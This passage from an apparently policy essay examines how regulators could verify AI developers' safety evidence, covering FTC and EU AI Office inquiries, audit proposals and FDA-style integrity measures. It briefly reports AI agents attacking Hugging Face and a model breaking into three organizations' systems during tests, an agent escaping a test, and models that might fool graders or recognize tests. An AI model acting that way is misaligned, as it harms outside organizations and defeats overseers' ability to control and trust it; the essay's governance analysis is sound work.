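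Federal investigators have also sought these records by subpoena. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

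The FTC can subpoena original records and might well compare them with what a company told its customers. But it would investigate after the event, focusing on whether the company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A developer that accurately described a dangerous model could face little risk from such an investigation.

### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. By mid-October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three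 organizations during security tests.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

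It may not have the power to pursue these cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in the copy published by Future of Life Institute, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Scannell thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape from a test counts as the developer putting it into service.

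An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also recounts this view. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the episode to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

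Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better, at least for a model the developer has never sold, but the Commission's fits the Act's purpose, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is on the market. A court may have to decide between them.

The dispute matters less for the records behind a released model's system card. Once a model is on the market, its developer has to show that it evaluated the model properly, and the Commission can ask for evidence even from tests run before the release. But if Scannell is right, the Commission generally could not demand those records until the model was released, whereas FDA's preapproval inspectors work before a drug goes on sale.

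### Employees as a source

Insiders exposed three of the eight best-known drug-data cases. Similarly, an employee may be the only person who knows that an AI developer's run list is incomplete. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

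A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a conflict over such disclosures. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

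The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that holds dangerous capabilities and customers' data needs rules on what its staff may share, but it could also use those rules to silence a critic. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. SB 53 might not reassure them, because METR is not a government authority and so is not among the recipients the law names.

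Cashton Briscoe, who reported the misconduct at Cetero, could call the FDA, whose inspectors had the legal right to examine the laboratory's door records. An employee of an AI developer can contact California's attorney general, but SB 53 provides no inspectors to examine the developer's records.

### Three proposals

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, because even thorough testing of a public model reveals little about a riskier one used only by staff. The paper defines four levels of assurance.

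| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, some confidential information | The best of current practice |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the system's inner workings, unredacted internal documents, staff interviews | Goal for the leading developers in the near term |
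| 3. High | Several years | Full access to the system's inner workings, authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. This limit is serious, because Able's laboratory could probably have satisfied an auditor who read documents and interviewed managers. The proposal lets auditors examine any area of concern only at the third level, but FDA inspectors have similar authority on visits of a week or two. They can work this quickly because they check a few claims thoroughly instead of vouching for the whole company. An AI auditor could do the same at the first level by asking for the complete run list behind one important figure.

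Brundage and colleagues mainly borrow from regulated industries such as drugs the idea that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own evidence. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that supervises the accountants of public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably do some of the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

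*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes that a developer get a regulator's permission before training a very large model and again before releasing it. The idea of forbidding sales until a company proves its product safe comes from FDA and aircraft regulation, though most of the proposal's details follow aircraft certification. FDA got this power after more than 100 people died in 1937 from a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze. The next year, Congress allowed FDA to inspect factories and require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale.

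Under the proposal, a developer would first give the regulator the model's specifications, a training schedule, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures. The regulator would monitor training, and during that time they would agree on requirements and an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would verify them before permitting release. To verify them, the regulator would need the original test records, much as FDA does. It would also need access during training.

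In 2024, the AI Now Institute drew a different lesson, describing FDA as a producer of information as well as a gatekeeper. Companies run expensive trials because they can't sell a drug without them, and FDA learns from reading the results of thousands of studies. FDA's case against Raptim, which depended on comparing two sponsors' data, supports this view.

For AI, the approach would require developers to submit results in a common format, preferably run by run. A regulator could then notice, for example, that one developer excludes far more runs than its competitors, but it would still need the original records to find out why. A regulator could collect such data even if it did not approve models, but developers would have less reason to produce good evidence if no decision depended on it.

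### Objections

Drug inspectors can compare a tablet's strength with an agreed limit, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will sabotage its work. *Certified Safe* lists writing requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its own plan. This is a good argument against giving a regulator a veto immediately, since its decisions could be arbitrary. It is a weaker argument against inspecting records, because an inspector doesn't need an agreed test to establish that a developer started 460 runs and reported 400.

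Speed is a harder problem. If an audit takes 20 weeks and the developer releases a model every six weeks, three more models will be out before it ends. FDA partly avoids this by relying on an earlier factory inspection when the next product involves similar work. A reviewer could likewise inspect a developer's testing department once a year, covering its graders, run lists and rules for excluding runs, and do a shorter check of each new model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar mix of occasional deep reviews, reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring. But the shorter check can't be a formality, because a new model may fool a grader that worked well on the last one, or recognize more of the tests.

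Regulators also lack staff. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that the EU unit with the new powers had 36 people. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe put the number working on AI safety at 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff. FDA's main pool of drug inspectors has about 20 factories per inspector. If the EU had a dozen leading developers to watch, a unit of 36 would have three people for each. That might be enough to trace a few claims a year, if they had the skills and computing power. METR had to rely on OpenAI for the computing power to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission can hire outside experts, and in July it announced a plan to build up European capacity for third-party evaluation.

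Some records are too sensitive to copy freely. Transcripts from a bioweapons test may contain usable instructions, and a prompt may reveal a trade secret or the answers to a test. But FDA inspectors regularly see trade secrets, and the law limits what the agency can disclose. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict agreements, or having an AI model summarize it. Letting auditors read the material is safer for this purpose, because otherwise they would be relying on another summary instead of the record. The public could still learn how many runs the developer excluded and how the omission changed the result, since neither would help anyone build a weapon.

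A regulator can keep too much secret even when the law permits it. FDA didn't tell its advisers about the fraud in the Ketek trial, and it refused to name the drugs that Cetero had tested. An AI regulator that did the same would leave customers relying on figures it knew were doubtful.

Inspectors can also end up favoring the companies they inspect. Some FDA reviewers took bribes in the 1980s, and a regulator that hires from the companies it oversees may come to share their outlook even without bribes. Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest if the developer pays them and can replace them, and FDA's experience with company-commissioned audits was poor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. Assigning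 auditors at random might help too.

Inspections may cost small developers too much. A €2 million audit would cost a company with €20 billion in annual sales 0.01 percent of that amount, and a company with €50 million 4 percent. The usual answer is to set a threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and *Certified Safe* would exempt models unless they were trained with a large amount of computing, though it also says that computing may be a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones. As training becomes more efficient, a small company could build a dangerous model below the threshold. A regulator could reduce the burden by asking small developers only to preserve their records, and inspecting only those whose models performed unusually well on tests of dangerous abilities.

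### Suspending trust in a developer's data

Suppose an AI regulator wanted its own version of the Application Integrity Policy, which lets FDA suspend its reviews of a company's applications. The regulator has found the 18 runs missing from the invented developer's system card, and then finds similar omissions in a second test.

An inspecting body would need the power to act without proving intent, because the question at this stage is whether anyone can rely on the figures. It would also have to decide which results are in doubt. If the developer used the same rule on "invalid" runs in 6 of the 20 tests in its last three system cards, those 6 results would be in doubt immediately. The other 14 would be in doubt too if the same staff had decided what to exclude, or if the same faulty software had kept the run lists.

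The regulator would then stop accepting the developer's own results on those points. Outside testers would check the old records and repeat the important tests. The developer would also have to meet conditions like FDA's for restoring trust, such as a signed corrective plan and another inspection, rather than just adding 18 runs to its table and republishing it.

Models already on sale would need a different measure. An AI regulator could publish a notice that certain safety claims about a model were unverified, similar to FDA's "BX" rating for doubtful generics. A bank might then require human approval for the hypothetical agent's work.

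FDA can impose most of this because the company is waiting for its approval. Suppose a new AI model would earn its developer €50 million a week and an investigation takes 20 weeks. If the developer needed approval, suspending the review for that long would cost it €1 billion in sales, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate quickly. If it didn't need approval, suspending the review wouldn't delay the release, and the developer could answer the regulator's letters at its own pace.

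The EU has the nearest substitute for FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission has to justify restricting or removing a product that people already use. At FDA, the sponsor has to show that its data are reliable, so doubt about the data can be enough on its own to keep the product from being sold.

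Large customers could put some of the missing pressure on developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and a government could refuse to buy from a developer whose data were under suspicion. An insurer could likewise refuse to insure that developer. The effect of either refusal would depend on how much the developer earns from those customers.

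Even a power to block releases would have less force over an AI developer than over a drug company. A drug company earns nothing from a drug it can't sell, but a developer can use an unreleased model to write its code and run its research. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorized deployment, including inside the company, as the first challenge to its scheme. This is one reason the scheme would require permission before training. But at that stage there would be no test runs of the new model to inspect, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's forecasts and on how reliable its records for earlier models had proved.
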